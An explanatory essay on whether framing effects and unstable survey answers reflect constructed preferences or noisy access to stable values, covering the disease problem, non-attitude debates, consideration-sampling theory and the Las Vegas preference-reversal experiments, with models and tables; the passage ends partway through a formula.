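# Framing effects: constructed preferences or noisy access to stable values

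## What framing effects are and two ways to explain them

A framing effect is a systematic difference in the answers people give to the same question when it is worded, ordered or divided differently. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have studied these effects for decades and still disagree about what causes them. Some think people already hold a settled view and the framing distorts their answers, while others think people form a view when asked.

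The standard example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and Program B, which offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose Program A, the sure option. Another group of 155 read the same story, but with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C "400 people will die", and under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose Program C, the sure option, while 78 percent chose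 Program D.

Programs A and C are the same, as are B and D, because saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400. Either choice is reasonable in itself, since both programs save 200 people on average and a person may reasonably like or dislike risk. The puzzle is that the majority's choice changed with the wording. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show any individual switching. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 percent) would have chosen the sure program in one wording and the gamble in the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

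Later researchers have usually found a smaller effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reran 13 psychological experiments on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, and the disease problem was among those that replicated. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put that project's effect at 0.60 standard deviations and found 0.69 in their own survey of 88,181 people in 47 countries. At least one study clearly failed to replicate the effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a choice about COVID restrictions, gave it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least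 as large as the effect in the 2014 project.

The pattern extends to money. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a 2025 replication, 84 percent of participants avoided risk when a problem concerned gains and 56 percent when it concerned losses. Another famous example produced a much smaller difference, with 11 percent of participants willing to spend 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 purchase and 7 percent willing to do so on a $125 purchase.

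In the latest large replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

| Experiment | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, disease problem | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
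| DeKay, usual descriptions | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

An old objection to the problem is that its descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. That reader would think the two wordings describe different programs and could answer them differently without being inconsistent. DeKay therefore gave 477 people sure options that stated both how many people would be saved and how many would not. The effect shrank by more than half but survived, whereas earlier, smaller studies with complete descriptions had mostly found none. Only 118 people saw the usual descriptions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The results suggest that much of the classic effect, but not all of it, comes from what the descriptions omit.

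### Frames, elicitation and invariance

A frame is a way of describing, ordering or asking about options that leaves the options unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman used the word slightly differently, to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities, which depends on habits and character as well as on the wording. Experimenters can directly vary the wording but not the conception, so "frame" has mostly come to mean the wording.

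Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a person's preference or judgment, such as asking for a choice between two options, a price, or a rating out of 100. Theories of rational choice assume that neither the frame nor the elicitation procedure affects preferences. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) divides this assumption, called invariance, into description invariance, which requires that preferences not depend on how someone describes the options, and procedure invariance, which requires that they not depend on the method of elicitation. Weighing satisfies procedure invariance because a pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order. Preferences often violate it, as when people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down, a pattern called preference reversal.

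Description invariance is hard to object to as an ideal. As Kahneman and Tversky state it in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), people who recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together should prefer the same option when they see them separately.

A frame can also divide a problem into parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions and told them to look at both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. 73 percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, even though it is $10 better whatever happens. The popular pair amounts to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760, while the opposite pair amounts to a 25 percent chance of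 winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these two combined gambles to 86 other students, all of them chose the better one. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a 2025 replication of research on whether people judge choices singly or together, found unusually large effects of presentation on risk taking.

The paired bets have a right answer, which is easy to see in the combined frame, but the disease problem doesn't, because neither program beats the other in every outcome.

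### Two models of an answer

Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where the relative height of two mountains should not reverse when the observer moves. The comparison is apt if preferences, like the heights of mountains, are fixed regardless of viewpoint, which is the point in dispute. In 1990, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler offered a better image of this dispute in a passage that Slovic quotes at the start of his review.

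Three baseball umpires' descriptions of their work illustrate three views of how people report their values. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which would mean that people know their values directly, the way they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which would mean that there is no value until the question produces one. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence favoured the third view. Framing effects count against the second, since a person who read off values without error would give the same answer under every wording. The first and third views remain possible, and each corresponds to a simple model.

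On the stable-value model, a person's answer under frame *f* on occasion *t* is

$$y_{ft} = v + s_f + e_t$$

Here *v* is the stable value, an evaluation that exists before the question is asked and is the same under every frame. The frame shift, *s*, is the part of the answer that moves in a consistent direction with the frame. The random error, *e*, varies from one answer to the next and averages to zero.

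On the construction model, the person assembles the answer from considerations that the question brings to mind:

$$y_f = w_{1f}\,x_1 + w_{2f}\,x_2 + \dots + w_{nf}\,x_n$$

Each *x* is the option's score on one consideration, and each *w* is the weight of that consideration under frame *f*. Random error can be added to this sum too. Slovic describes models of this kind, in which the trade-off between an option's attributes depends on the type of response the experimenter asks for. The equation has no *v*. Every frame supplies a set of weights, and no frame's weights are more correct than another's.

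An invented example shows how both explanations can fit the same ratings. Suppose a sure program scores 80 for the lives it rescues and 30 for the deaths it accepts. A wording about rescue gives these scores weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the rating is 65. A wording about deaths gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the rating is 50. The stable-value explanation fits both ratings if *v* is 50 and the rescue wording adds 15 points. It fits equally well if *v* is 65 and the deaths wording subtracts 15, or if *v* is 57.5 and each wording shifts the rating by 7.5 in opposite directions. Adding any constant to *v* and subtracting it from every frame shift leaves the predictions unchanged. So even if a stable value exists, we cannot determine it from ratings under different frames without a further assumption, such as that one frame is free of distortion or that the shifts cancel.

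### Why random error is not enough

Random noise around a stable value cannot by itself explain framing effects on average ratings, because with noise alone the averages under the two frames would converge as the number of answers grew. Suppose a person's answers scatter around the underlying value with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one frame also adds 15 points to every answer. The average of 100 answers under that frame has a standard error of 2 points (20 divided by the square root of 100), so it will be about 15 points too high, give or take 2. With 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.2, but the average is still about 15 points too high.

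Someone who chooses by a fixed value plus random error takes the sure program equally often under both wordings, because neither the value nor the error depends on the wording. With groups the size of those in the 1981 study, chance differences have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the observed gap was 50 points.

The stable-value view therefore needs systematic distortion as well as noise. This doesn't undermine the view, since a thermometer can be both biased and unsteady, and noise in the evaluation process can itself push answers in one direction if it does not average to zero. However, collecting more answers in the same frame will not remove the distortion.

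### Where the predictions differ

Repeating an identical question is a weak test of the two models because answers can be steady under both. In the stable-value model, answers scatter around *v* plus the frame shift, and in the construction model they scatter around a weighted sum. The models' predictions differ only when the wording stays the same and the context changes, for example when a different item comes earlier in the questionnaire. If people construct their answers, new considerations should change those answers, especially on unfamiliar subjects. A defender of stable values has to count such changes as error or as another kind of shift.

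Rankings are more informative than ratings. A frame that adds the same amount to every item's rating leaves the order unchanged, but one that changes the weights can reverse it. Suppose the program above, which went from 65 to 50, has a rival that scores 50 for rescue and 60 for deaths. Under the same two sets of weights, the rival goes from 53 to 56, so it ranks below the program in the first frame and above it in the second. The disease problem contains a similar reversal, so a uniform shift cannot explain it. The stable-value model can still explain the reversal if the shift differs between options, as it would if describing outcomes as deaths made sure losses look especially bad. But a model that allows any shift for each option in each frame can't be tested, because it fits any data.

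If people have stable underlying values, experience and reflection should shrink the distortion from framing, and people who started from different frames should end up with the same preferences. People who construct their preferences could also become more consistent by adopting a rule and sticking to it, but that rule may depend on the frame in which they practised. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires knowing where people converge. Rachev and colleagues found a hint that the effect shrinks with experience. Among the 6,946 participants in their survey who recognised the disease problem, it was roughly a fifth smaller (in log-odds) than overall. But recognising the problem is a poor measure of having thought it through, and Kahneman and Tversky found violations of invariance as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.

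A direct test is to show people both frames. Someone with a stable value should come to see at least one of their conflicting answers as a mistake, and settle on the other or on something in between. Someone who constructs preferences has nothing to check the answers against, and may stay torn or settle on the answer they gave to the first frame. For the paired bets, adding up the totals resolves the conflict. For the disease problem, Kahneman and Tversky report that people who saw their own conflicting answers were puzzled, and that even after rereading they still wanted the sure program in one version, the gamble in the other, and consistency as well. They compared this to a perceptual illusion, a comparison that fits either explanation. Two lines can still look unequal after a ruler has shown that they match, so the persistent conflict doesn't prove that people lack a stable value. The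 disease problem, however, has no agreed standard to check the answers against. Kahneman and Tversky considered converting every version of a problem into one standard description, but then had to ask whether people should judge a health policy by total mortality, deaths from disease, or deaths from the particular disease under study.

A description that mentions both gains and losses isn't automatically neutral either. Gaines included a version that stated lives saved and deaths together, and people chose the sure option more often under it than under either of the other two versions. If it had simply cancelled opposite distortions, the answers should have fallen between those to the other two. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions hardly changed choices under the gain wording but changed them a good deal under the loss wording, so most of the narrowing between the two came from the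 loss side.

A decomposition is one way of splitting a question into sub-questions whose answers someone then combines. In factored evaluation, for example, people or models each judge a small part of an answer with little context. If stable values lie behind these partial judgments, correcting the distortions could in principle make different decompositions produce the same verdict. If each sub-question instead prompts its own considerations and weights, there may be no verdict that is independent of how the question is split.

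## 1964 to 2004: Unstable survey answers as missing opinions or as measurement error

Framing experiments change the wording of a question, but many people change their answer even when the wording stays the same. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same Americans identical policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

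Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that most correlations between answers given two years apart were between .3 and .5. The lowest, for the least stable question, was .24, while party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion. Real changes of mind were an unlikely explanation, because the public's overall division on each issue hardly moved, so changes in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Real change should also have accumulated, making the correlations lower over four years than over two, but they were about the same.

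### Fixed opinions and coin flips

Converse proposed that some people have a firm opinion on an issue and give it every time they are asked, while the rest have no opinion but answer anyway, as if flipping a coin. Researchers came to call the second group's answers non-attitudes.

If 6 people in 20 have fixed opinions and the other 14 guess, about 7 of the guessers will land on the same side twice by luck, which accounts for the 13 in 20 who did not switch. Under this model, the 7 who switched must all be guessers, so their answers in the second and third interviews should be uncorrelated. The 13 who did not switch are 6 people with opinions and 7 guessers, so their answers should correlate at 6/13, or about .46.

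Converse tried this test on the least stable question, which asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted correlations of .00 for people who had switched and .47 for everyone else, and the actual figures were .004 and .49. Other questions fitted the model less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on the power and housing question.

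The same results would appear if all 20 people had an opinion, with equal numbers on each side, but each person reported it correctly only 77 percent of the time. About 13 in 20 would again take the same side twice, the switchers' next answers would again be uncorrelated with their earlier ones, and the correlation for everyone else would again be .46. With simple for-or-against answers, researchers can't use three interviews to distinguish this population from one with 14 guessers. A fourth interview would help only a little, since 39 percent of people would give the same answer all four times if most were guessing, compared with 36 percent if all had opinions.

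Converse saw a version of the problem and conceded in a footnote that people who seemed to be guessing could have been so torn that they were equally likely to give either answer. He thought this absurd, because a large part of the public would have to be perfectly torn on the question while hardly anyone leaned slightly to one side.

Better evidence for missing opinions came from people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The questions seemed to work well enough for people who cared about the subject.

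### Correcting for unreliable questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data, assuming that people have real opinions but that vague questions and answer categories measure them with error. Achen estimated the size of this error and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in people's answers to it.

The estimate depends on reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people and not from random error. A weak correlation between two interviews could mean either low reliability or real change. A third interview separates them, because real change accumulates and random error doesn't. The simplest version of the method, which David Heise published in 1969, assumes the same reliability, *ρ*, in every interview. If *s* is the correlation between people's true opinions in two successive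 interviews, the observed correlations are

$$r_{12} = \rho\,s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\,s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the reliability, and dividing an observed correlation by the reliability gives the estimated stability:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{12}}{\rho}$$

Some invented figures show how much depends on the correlation between the first and last interviews.

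| Correlation between successive interviews | Correlation between first and third | Reliability | Estimated stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .16 | 1.00 | .40 |
| .40 | .32 | .50 | .80 |
| .40 | .40 | .40 | 1.00 |

Converse's data resemble the bottom row, since the correlations were about as high over four years as over two. Converse took this pattern as a sign of guessing, but after correction for measurement error it implies that opinions were almost perfectly stable. Hardly anyone changed their opinion under either interpretation. The disagreement is over whether the people who gave inconsistent answers had an opinion at all.

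The correction assumes that errors in different interviews are unrelated and that people's opinions in the third interview depend on those in the first only through those in the second. According to *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, a critique of how communication researchers use this kind of model, violating the second assumption can make reliability look too low and stability too high. For example, someone who sincerely changed sides in 1958 and changed back by 1960 would look like a person with a constant opinion and one bad answer.

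Low reliability also doesn't show whether the fault lies with the question or the person. Converse had already objected that it makes little sense to call a question unreliable if it works perfectly for some people and not at all for others. Achen replied that the amount of error hardly varied with people's characteristics, though it should vary a great deal if uninformed people are guessing. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five three-wave surveys and found that it depended on features of the question, such as the number of answer options.

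### Opinions on laws nobody has heard of

Non-attitudes certainly exist. Smith describes a national survey in which 26 to 31 percent of people gave opinions on two extremely obscure bills, and another in the Cincinnati area in which 33 percent took sides on a law that didn't exist. When surveys explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points.

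But these answers were often not random. Many people who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, guessed from its name that it would curb inflation and supported it for that reason. They had no opinion of the act before the question, and formed one from its name and their general view of the economy. Anyone who reasoned the same way two years later would give the same answer, and it would fit their other opinions. High reliability therefore doesn't prove that an opinion existed before the question.

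A "don't know" answer can also hide one or more opinions. In the 1960 election survey, about 41 percent of the answers that took no side came from people who were unsure or said it depended, and about 53 percent came from people who said they had no opinion. Smith concluded that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum and that Converse had divided his two groups too sharply.

### Sampling from what comes to mind

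In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman argued that both sides wrongly assumed that a normal person has one coherent attitude on each issue. They also complained that "measurement error" explained very little. By most estimates it made up half or more of the variation in answers, but nobody had said what it consisted of.

They proposed that most people hold reasons for and against most policies, which they called considerations. When a question comes, people answer by averaging whichever considerations happen to come to mind. Chance plays a part in this, and recently used considerations are more likely to come up. (Later psychologists built detailed models of choice on the same idea of sampling from memory.)

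Suppose that someone has six reasons to support a policy and four to oppose it, and answers from the first one that comes to mind, with each equally likely. They will support the policy 60 percent of the time and give the same answer in two interviews only 52 percent of the time (0.6 squared plus 0.4 squared). Now suppose that an earlier question makes each supporting reason twice as likely to come to mind as each opposing one. Support rises to 75 percent, although the person still has the same ten reasons. The same process produces both random error and a framing effect. Someone who thinks of more reasons before answering, or whose reasons nearly all point one way, will answer more consistently.

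One teacher in their data answered almost exactly as the model describes. In May the teacher strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. The teacher had views on the subject, and the reversal doesn't look much like a single opinion measured with a vague question. The model also accounts for a well-known Cold War experiment, in which 37 percent of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73 percent would if they were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness.

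Zaller and Feldman looked directly for conflicting considerations in a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Just after answering, some people described what had gone through their minds, and 36 to 48 percent of them showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Others had to say what each side of the issue brought to mind before they answered, and about 75 percent of them showed some ambivalence. Remarks made after an answer matched it better than remarks made before, with average correlations of about .7 and .4. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of this gap to errors in recording answers, but people may also have been justifying the answers they had just given.

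The theory still leaves some room for a stable underlying value. The ten reasons in the example are stable, so a defender of stable values could treat their average as the person's true opinion and a lopsided sample as distortion. But that average depends on which reasons belong in the list and how much each should count, and the survey doesn't determine either.

### Hearing the other frame

If framing effects come from a lopsided sample of considerations, hearing the opposite frame should weaken them. Druckman tested this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) with several framing problems, including the disease problem, under four conditions. Some participants read one frame and answered alone, as in the original experiments. Others read one frame and then the opposite one. The rest discussed the problem before answering, in groups whose members had read either the same frame or different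 frames.

People who answered alone showed the usual framing effects. Exposure to opposing frames largely removed these effects, as did discussion among people who had read different frames. Discussion among people who had read the same frame reduced them less. The classic experiments therefore probably overstate how easily a frame can change opinion in politics, where opponents usually offer competing frames.

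This result fits either explanation of framing. People with a stable value could use the opposite frame to correct for the one they read first, while people without a stable value would have more to draw on when they answer. Participants who have read both frames also have much the same information, so they may agree because of what the two frames together told them. To show that participants had recovered an earlier value, an experiment would need to measure that value before they saw any frame.

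### What averaging can show

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder tested Achen's argument with less reliance on a statistical model, by averaging people's answers to many questions in the same broad area, such as economic policy or moral issues. The averages grew steadily more stable as the number of questions increased, and could become almost as stable as party loyalty.

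Averaging should raise the correlation between answers if each answer contains a real leaning plus independent random error. If single answers correlate at .40 and all measure the same thing, averages of ten answers should correlate at .87, or (10 × .40) / (1 + 9 × .40). It is hard to see how random answers could produce such an increase, so the increase is good evidence against the idea that most people have no political views.

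However, a stable average across many economic questions shows that people have a general leaning on the economy, but they may still have no settled opinion on a particular issue such as public housing. *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) attributed about one seventh of the variation in answers on a set of prominent American issues to a general left–right ideology, three sevenths to people's lasting views on particular issues, and three sevenths to instability. The sampling theory predicts stable averages too, because many samples from the same set of considerations will together resemble the whole set.

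Averaging also does not remove the effect of a shared frame, and a frame that affects some people more than others can raise the correlation between interviews. Suppose that stable values account for 30 percent of the variation in answers, people's lasting reactions to a shared frame for 20 percent, and random error for 50 percent. Averages of 20 answers will correlate at .95 between interviews, but two fifths of their stable variation comes from the frame. Without the frame in the second interview, the correlation falls to .73, assuming that reactions to the frame are unrelated to the values. Testing for a stable value therefore requires changing the frame between interviews as well as asking more questions.

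### A 2026 reanalysis

In the latest large study, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both of the original explanations. They ran 59 surveys, most of which asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates and repeated the choice a few questions later. In the 53 surveys they used as a baseline, an average of 23 percent of people changed their answer. People could hardly have changed their minds in so short a time, and they seemed not to notice the repetition.

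Jenke and King improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey. Instability rose slightly for two and fell slightly for the other two, with no change larger than chance could explain. This is evidence that poor wording does not cause most of the instability, although very complicated questions produced much more instability than simple ones.

They also put the same prompt before both versions of a choice, to bring the same considerations to mind each time. This didn't reduce instability either, which they took as evidence that shifting considerations aren't a major cause. But it is weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman, because a shared prompt makes answers steadier among people who already lean its way but can push people who lean the other way closer to an even split, and the two effects may cancel out.

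Jenke and King instead attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions. In one experiment they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them, and asked them to choose between A and B for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45 percent of people mixed their choices. Across eight such experiments, an average of 50.5 percent did so. Some of these people may have been hedging, so mixed choices don't prove that the decisions were random.

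Consistency also depended on how long people took to answer. People who spent about two seconds on a choice answered no more consistently than chance, and even those who took ten seconds or more changed their answer about 22 percent of the time. Jenke and King believe people have clear preferences on many issues, but they acknowledge that lasting preferences and judgments formed when needed would produce the same observable answers.

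## 1968 to 1995: Preference reversals and the claim that preferences are constructed

Much of the change in survey answers from one interview to the next may be due to chance. But in experiments with bets, most people who contradicted themselves did so in the same direction, which chance cannot explain.

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that the odds of winning and losing mostly determined which bets people chose, while the sums of money mostly determined the prices they put on them. This suggested that some pairs of bets would produce preference reversals. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports their first search for such pairs, with students, and *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a later one in a Las Vegas casino.

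### A pair of bets in Las Vegas

One of the casino pairs has become the standard example. The safer bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12) - \tfrac{1}{12}(24) = 11 - 2 = 9, \qquad \tfrac{2}{12}(79) - \tfrac{10}{12}(5) = \tfrac{158 - 50}{12} = 9$$

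Players chose the two bets about equally often. Later, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. About 88 percent priced the long shot higher, and Slovic reports that the figure was 87 percent among players who had chosen the safer bet. A player's choice therefore barely helped predict which bet they would price higher.

The players had good reason to name honest prices. After a player named a price, the dealer spun a roulette wheel to generate a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for that offer. Otherwise, the player had to play the bet. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to someone who asks for 12. If the wheel produces an offer of 10, that player has to play the bet and misses the chance to sell it for more than it is worth. Asking for only 6 is also a mistake, because the player may have to sell for 7.

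The game ran for ten weeks on a balcony of the Four Queens casino, and 44 people completed it, including seven Las Vegas dealers. Players chose the value of their chips, usually 5 cents, and nobody played for large sums. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 81 percent of the time, while those who had chosen the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 10 percent of the time.

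Sellers' habit of asking for too much might have explained these prices, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also used bets that lost money on average, each the mirror image of a favourable one. Players named the sum they would pay to avoid playing. The predicted reversal was to choose the long shot over the other bet but offer more to avoid it. A general tendency to overprice bets would have worked against this reversal, yet it followed 76 percent of the choices of the long shot. This figure is less reliable than the one for favourable bets, because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the answers, in which a player had treated one bet of the pair as good and the other as bad.

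### Could it be carelessness?

The simplest defence of stable preferences is that people know which bet they prefer but sometimes slip when reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea on their first experiment, in which 173 students chose between imaginary bets and then priced them. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the true preferences are for the safer bet, and that people report the opposite of their true preference with probability *r* when they choose and *s* when they price. The shares of answers that favour the safer bet are then

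$$\text{choices: } p(1-r) + (1-p)r, \qquad \text{prices: } p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

In the experiment, 51 percent of choices favoured the safer bet but only about 12 percent of prices did. If the choices were evenly split because true preferences were, the prices should have been evenly split too, however often people made mistakes. Nor do people seem to have chosen almost at random, since most students never described a preference as "slight", and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for *p*, the proportion of true preferences that favoured the safer bet, they needed *p*(1 − *p*) to equal about .295, but it cannot exceed .25. Their two other experiments also gave impossible values.

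This rules out errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not errors that tend to push some prices upwards. Someone pricing a 99 percent chance of winning $4 can hardly go much too high, because no sensible price exceeds $4. They have far more room to overprice a one-in-three chance of winning $16. In the stable-value model, this kind of lopsided error is part of the frame shift.

The third experiment also made slips a less plausible explanation for the reversals. In it, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and another five did so sometimes.

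The experimenter then interviewed these eleven students and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after seeing that their answers would let someone take their money indefinitely through a series of trades known as a money pump. The last two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

In a transcript of one such interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, but had priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein took him through the trades. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he liked better, and sell that back to her for 401. He would again own no bets, but would have lost 149 points. The student saw the problem at once and laughed.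 He considered lowering the 550, but said that going below 400 would only make him "look rational", because the long shot was worth more to him than that. He was equally sure that he would be happier playing the safer bet.

But the student had priced the safer bet at the most it could pay, and said he would have gone higher if he could. His preference for near-certainty may have been real but impossible to express as a price. A defender of stable values can say that his price understated how much he valued the bet. The student himself did not treat either answer as a mistake.

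### Economists try to remove the effect

The result mattered more to economists than to psychologists, because economic theories treat choices and prices as two signs of the same preference. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result as it applied to economics. For *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws that would make it irrelevant to economic theory, and designed their experiments to address them.

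Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, in case earlier participants hadn't bothered to think. They let people say that they were indifferent, in case a forced choice between equally good bets was being mistaken for a preference. They controlled for the order of the tasks and the effect of money already won, and checked whether people were setting prices as if bargaining. They also had economists run the sessions, in case people behaved oddly in front of psychologists. The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott concluded that the problem might go beyond inconsistent preferences, and that people might not be maximising anything even in very simple choices.

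Other economists raised the stakes. Slovic reports that Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel increased the face value of the payoffs in 1982 and made one bet in a pair worth more on average than the other, so that an inconsistent answer could be costly. They still found many reversals. In the same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses. Reversals were somewhat less frequent than in Grether and Plott's study but remained common. Experimenters did not eliminate them until around 1990, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

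These results weaken the idea that people could report one consistent preference if they tried harder. Incentives may still matter, since the reversal rate fell in Reilly's study. A person may also try hard without knowing which of two conflicting answers to correct.

### Which assumption fails

A reversal can come about in two ways. The person's preferences may go round in a circle, or the price may not match what the person would accept in a choice. To see why, call the safer bet *H* (for its high probability of winning) and the long shot *L*, and call their prices *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>L</sub>. A typical reversal consists of choosing *H* over *L* while pricing *L* higher. If procedure invariance holds, each bet is exactly as good as its price, and the answers form a circle:

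$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L \succ C_H$$

Here ∼ means "is as good as" and ≻ means "is better than". The last step holds because more money is better than less. The chain begins and ends with the same sum, so it implies that the sum is better than itself. Either the preferences are intransitive, meaning that they form a circle, as here, or at least one bet is better or worse than its price.

Some economists had explained reversals by giving up transitivity. Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden applied to reversals in 1983, allows intransitive preferences because people judge an option partly by what they would miss by not taking the alternative. Others kept transitivity and attributed reversals to the pricing game. Since the wheel decides whether the player sells, naming a price is itself a kind of gamble, and a player who breaks certain other rules of utility theory might not name the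 lowest price they would accept.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a cash option to each pair of bets. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenters also ask this person to choose between $5 and each bet. If the prices are accurate, the person should choose the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safer bet, which would make the three choices circular. Any other answers show that at least one price was inconsistent with the choices.

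| Long shot or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | What it implies | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Intransitive choices, prices in line | About 10% |
| $5 | $5 | Long shot overpriced | Nearly two-thirds |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced | Under 10% |
| $5 | Safer bet | Both prices out of line | Roughly a fifth |

The experiment used 18 sets of two bets and a sum of cash. People reversed at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. The cash amounts were fixed in advance, so the diagnosis covers only the reversals in which the cash fell between the person's two prices. About 90 percent of those reversals involved a failure of procedure invariance, mostly because people asked more for the long shot than it was worth to them in a choice. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions in 1990 with a somewhat different method.

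"Overpriced" here means only that the price was high compared with the choices. The experiment does not show whether the prices overstated the appeal of the long shot or the choices understated it, and Slovic warns against assuming that choices reveal the true preference.

The result is less damaging to the idea of stable values than intransitive preferences would have been. Someone with intransitive preferences might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single value for each option can produce that pattern. If most reversals had been of this kind, even an error-free method could not have recovered a stable value for each bet. Instead, choices among the two bets and the cash were mostly consistent with one another. Prices always give a consistent ranking too, but in a reversal it differs from the ranking given by choices.

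### Why prices and choices differ

In the 1971 study, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and then lower it, usually by too little, to allow for the odds and the possible loss. This hardly matters for the safer bet, whose price should be close to the prize, but a long shot needs a large reduction. People choosing between the bets have no obvious number to start from.

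A more general explanation is compatibility, the idea that people give a feature more weight when it resembles the form of the answer. A price is in dollars, and so are the winnings, whereas a probability has to be translated into dollars first. The question about price may also simply draw attention to the money. For simple bets with a probability *P* of winning an amount *W*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman expressed this by scoring each bet as

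$$\log P + k \log W$$

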